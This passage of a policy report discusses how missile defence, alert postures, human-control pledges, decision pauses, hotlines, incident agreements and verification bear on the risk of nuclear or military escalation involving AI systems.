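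Against a large arsenal, the same shield works best for a country that has struck first. Suppose it can stop 50 missiles and the rival has 400. If the rival attacks first, 350 get through. If the country with the shield strikes first and destroys 90% of the rival's missiles, only 40 are left to retaliate, and the shield can stop them all. In the first-strike model, the shield slightly reduces the harm a country suffers if it is attacked first but removes nearly all the harm it suffers if it attacks first, which lowers the threshold for striking first. The rival can work this out too, which gives it a reason to build more missiles or launch on warning.

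Governments disagree about whether Golden Dome would be stabilising. President Trump's executive order of January 2025 called for a shield against "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", which it said would deter attacks and protect America's ability to retaliate. In May 2025 Russia and China jointly called the plan deeply destabilising, saying it ignored the link between offensive and defensive weapons and would encourage strikes on missiles before launch. China's foreign ministry later said the plan had strong offensive implications and could turn space into a battlefield, and urged Washington to drop it. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, was milder, calling it a sovereign matter for the United States that would make talks on strategic stability necessary.

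Russia had such fears before Golden Dome. Barrett reports that they grew after two American scholars argued in 2006 that the United States might be able to disarm Russia, partly because of American missile defences. In 2018 President Putin presented several new weapons as responses to those defences, including Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Missile defence may therefore have encouraged the kind of autonomous nuclear weapon that leaves people the least control.

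A missile defense with a credible limit on its size would probably help more than it harmed. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 set such a limit, but the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. Because Golden Dome is explicitly meant to counter peer powers as well as countries with small arsenals, Russia and China have little reason to assume that it will stay small.

### Lower alert and the end of launch on warning

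A government can take missiles off alert by storing their warheads separately, as China is thought to do, so that no false alarm can lead to a launch within minutes. Barrett suggests that the United States consider doing this with some of its land-based missiles, in a way that Russia could verify.

The main objection to taking missiles off alert is that both sides might race to restore them in a crisis. If one side needs 24 hours and the other six, the slower side may fear an attack during the 18 hours when only the other side's missiles are ready. The US government used a version of this argument in 2010. How much the race matters depends on which other weapons would survive an attack. If both sides have submarines at sea, being first to restore the silo missiles gains little, but a country that relies almost entirely on its silos could lose nearly all its nuclear weapons. This favours taking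 only some missiles off alert and leaving the submarines as they are.

A government could instead keep its missiles ready but stop planning to launch them on warning. Because the missiles would already be ready, a crisis would not start a race to put them back on alert, and the president would gain time whether or not the opponent did the same. Critics reply that an attacker would be more tempted to strike the silos if it expected the missiles to still be in them. The opponent also could not see the change, so it would have no reason to relax its own posture.

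Governments are not moving in this direction. In the SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) find that nuclear-armed states seem to be holding more firmly to launch on warning and its variants. Some analysts think India is also building the capability to launch on warning, partly because it now keeps some missiles in sealed canisters that allow warheads to be fitted in advance. Barrett notes that reassuring Russia could also conflict with 2013 US guidance, which required the ability to attack an opponent's nuclear forces.

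### What do human-control pledges promise?

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first such agreement between the two countries. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* notes that it followed months of reported Chinese reluctance to discuss nuclear arms at all. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment in 2022 that also covered actions "critical to informing" such a decision.

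Few other nuclear powers have followed. Pakistan endorsed a 2024 international blueprint on military AI that included human control of nuclear weapons. As of October 2025, Su and colleagues found no clear official position from Russia, India, Israel or North Korea. The commander of Russia's missile forces had said only that replacing a human in the decision was "currently impractical".

Washington and Beijing have since extended the idea beyond nuclear weapons. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives only this American account. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge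 of military AI*, 2026). It is unclear, for example, whether jamming a coastal radar would count as a major operation.

These pledges rule out a launch by software alone, which would leave leaders no time to decide, but they add no time when a person already makes the decision. A president who has six minutes and sees only an AI system's summary of the sensor data still makes a human decision, even if the summary is wrong. Su and colleagues point out that states have not specified which steps before the decision must be left to humans. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow autonomous launch but have not formally committed to renouncing it.

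Some non-nuclear states object to requiring a human decision to use nuclear weapons because they fear it would make nuclear use by humans look legitimate. According to Su and colleagues, this concern led the United States to leave the sentence on nuclear weapons out of its 2023 declaration on military AI when it sought other countries' support.

### Pauses and limits on automatic response

Armed forces can also build a pause into their software. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) proposes that they set common rules for acting on an AI system's stated confidence. A high-confidence identification could allow immediate action, a medium one would require human review, and a low one would require more information. Human review takes place only in doubtful cases, so commanders keep most of the system's speed.

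This scheme depends on the confidence score being right. Software that has never processed data on sunlight reflected from clouds at a certain angle may report an attack with high confidence, and the rule would then skip the review when it was needed. Kreps writes about battlefield targeting, where a mistake is less catastrophic. For nuclear warning, the harm a mistake could do is a better reason for a pause than a low confidence score.

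The same principle could limit automatic responses in conventional war. A ship's defences could fire automatically at an incoming missile but need an officer's order to attack the launcher, as in the bloodless version of the invented clash in the strait. This rule would barely weaken the ship's defence, because the missile is the immediate threat and attacking the launcher can usually wait a few minutes.

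Kreps illustrates the drawback of a pause with a hypothetical case in which two allied teams receive the same intelligence. One fires at once on the software's recommendation while the other waits for a review, so the joint strike is late and aircraft waste fuel. Kreps reports that NATO members already use different confidence thresholds.

A more drastic pause is to switch a system off. According to CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails*, the 2023 declaration asks governments to be able to disengage or deactivate military AI that shows "unintended behavior". About sixty countries have now endorsed the declaration, though it is not binding. Su and colleagues suggest a similar shutdown mechanism for AI in nuclear forces. It would have to be hard for an enemy to trigger, or the enemy could use it to blind the country it protects.

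### Hotlines and rules for encounters

A hotline shortens verification time because the other side often knows what an ambiguous event was. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963. After Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were taking off to help the ship, not to join the war.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes closely matching announcements from the White House and China's State Council. Shortly before the agreement, American and Chinese security experts described the kind of case the channel might serve, in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network and one government has minutes to decide whether the other attacked it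 (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026).

A government's denial that it attacked is weak evidence, since a government that had attacked would deny it too. The denial is more convincing if it comes with something the other side can check, such as the location of a faulty drone or the time at which it will shut down. The other side also has to take the call, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined one from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for the two governments to talk regularly.

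Rules agreed in advance can make a call between the two sides unnecessary. Under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, American and Soviet ships had to keep their distance and could not simulate attacks on each other, and the two navies had to meet every year. Naval officers generally regard it as a success, although relations were improving at the time for other reasons.

The 1972 agreement has a gap for drones. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and then struck it. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, argues that the pilot's conduct would have broken the agreement if the American aircraft had been crewed.

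Michael Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, which would create a forum where governments share information about the machine-learning systems their militaries deploy. It could build on existing US-Chinese talks about incidents at sea. If a navy knew that a rival's drones turned for home when they lost their signal, it would be less likely to mistake one for an attacker. But an enemy could use the same information to divert the drones by jamming them.

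The SIPRI report makes a related set of proposals:

- rules of conduct for AI-enabled forces, modelled on the 1972 agreement and a 1989 US-Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities;
- hotlines for incidents involving AI, which Su and colleagues think could be particularly useful to India and Pakistan;
- an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, which might also have to cover conventional systems able to carry nuclear weapons;
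- national declarations on how each nuclear power uses AI, perhaps endorsed by the UN Security Council.

Su and colleagues prefer rules about behaviour because states are unlikely to give up whole technologies that promise an advantage. A ban on autonomous nuclear systems looks easier than most, since none is thought to be in operation, but Russia would have to accept limits on Poseidon.

### What the 2026 summit and UN talks produced

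The third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 endorsed a non-binding set of principles on human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing and training. The United States and China were not among them. About sixty countries, including the United States, had endorsed the previous summit's document in 2024, so support had shrunk.

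UN talks have also produced few binding commitments. In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia voted against it. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and their expert group began 2026 with a draft text but no agreement on whether it should become law. In May 2026 the five-yearly review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document, even though its chair had reduced the draft to the treaty's most basic principles.

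### Why a pause is hard to adopt alone

At the Spanish summit, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits but don't want to be the only ones restrained. The table illustrates this dilemma using invented values, with higher numbers meaning better outcomes for the country choosing.

| Country's choice | If the rival pauses | If the rival acts at machine speed |
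|---|---|---|
| Pause for human review | 3 | 0 |
| Act at machine speed | 4 | 1 |

Both countries do better if both pause (3 points each) than if neither does (1 point each). But each gains one point by being fast, whatever the rival does, so neither pauses and both end up with 1 point.

If resilience would let the rival's forces survive a fast attack, exploiting the rival's pause might be worth only 2 instead of 4. In that case, a country that expects its rival to pause does best by pausing too. It still needs some assurance that the rival will pause, because pausing alone remains the worst outcome.

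Some measures avoid the dilemma because they help a country even if no other country adopts them. A government reduces its own risk of starting a war by mistake if it protects its command network, requires a second kind of sensor to confirm a warning, or stops planning to launch on warning. These steps require money and a government willing to face objections at home, but no treaty.

### How far could anyone check?

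Rivals would find it much easier to check behaviour than software.

| Measure | What a rival could observe |
|---|---|
| Warheads stored away from missiles | A good deal with inspections, less by satellite |
| Submarines kept far from coasts | Very little without finding the submarines |
| No launch on warning | Almost nothing before a real alarm |
| Human control of nuclear use | Published procedures, but not the software in use |
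| Rules for encounters | Distances and manoeuvres, on radar and video |
| A hotline | Whether someone answers |

Lamberth and Scharre (2023) cite a general obstacle identified by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, which is that revealing enough to prove compliance can also reveal weaknesses. An inspector who read the code that controls a ship's defences would learn how to defeat them. The owner could also replace the code after the inspector left. The United States and Russia met a simpler version of this problem in 1994, when they agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other. Neither could check that the other had complied, and either could have restored the targets within minutes.

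Checks on nuclear weapons have also weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) points out that the new US-Chinese arrangements on AI have no means of verification or enforcement. Lonergan therefore treats them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, rather than as arms control.

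Perry World House thinks some of these obstacles are overstated. Armed forces adopt AI more slowly than companies develop it, so an agreement would not go out of date with every new model. Many of the methods for testing AI are already public because much of the technology is commercial. Governments could refer to these methods without exposing secret programmes.

Kreps wants every AI recommendation to carry a record of the time, model version, threshold applied and supporting evidence, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident. A government could show a rival part of this record to support its claim that a drone had malfunctioned. The rival might suspect a forgery, but it could compare the times and positions with its own radar data.
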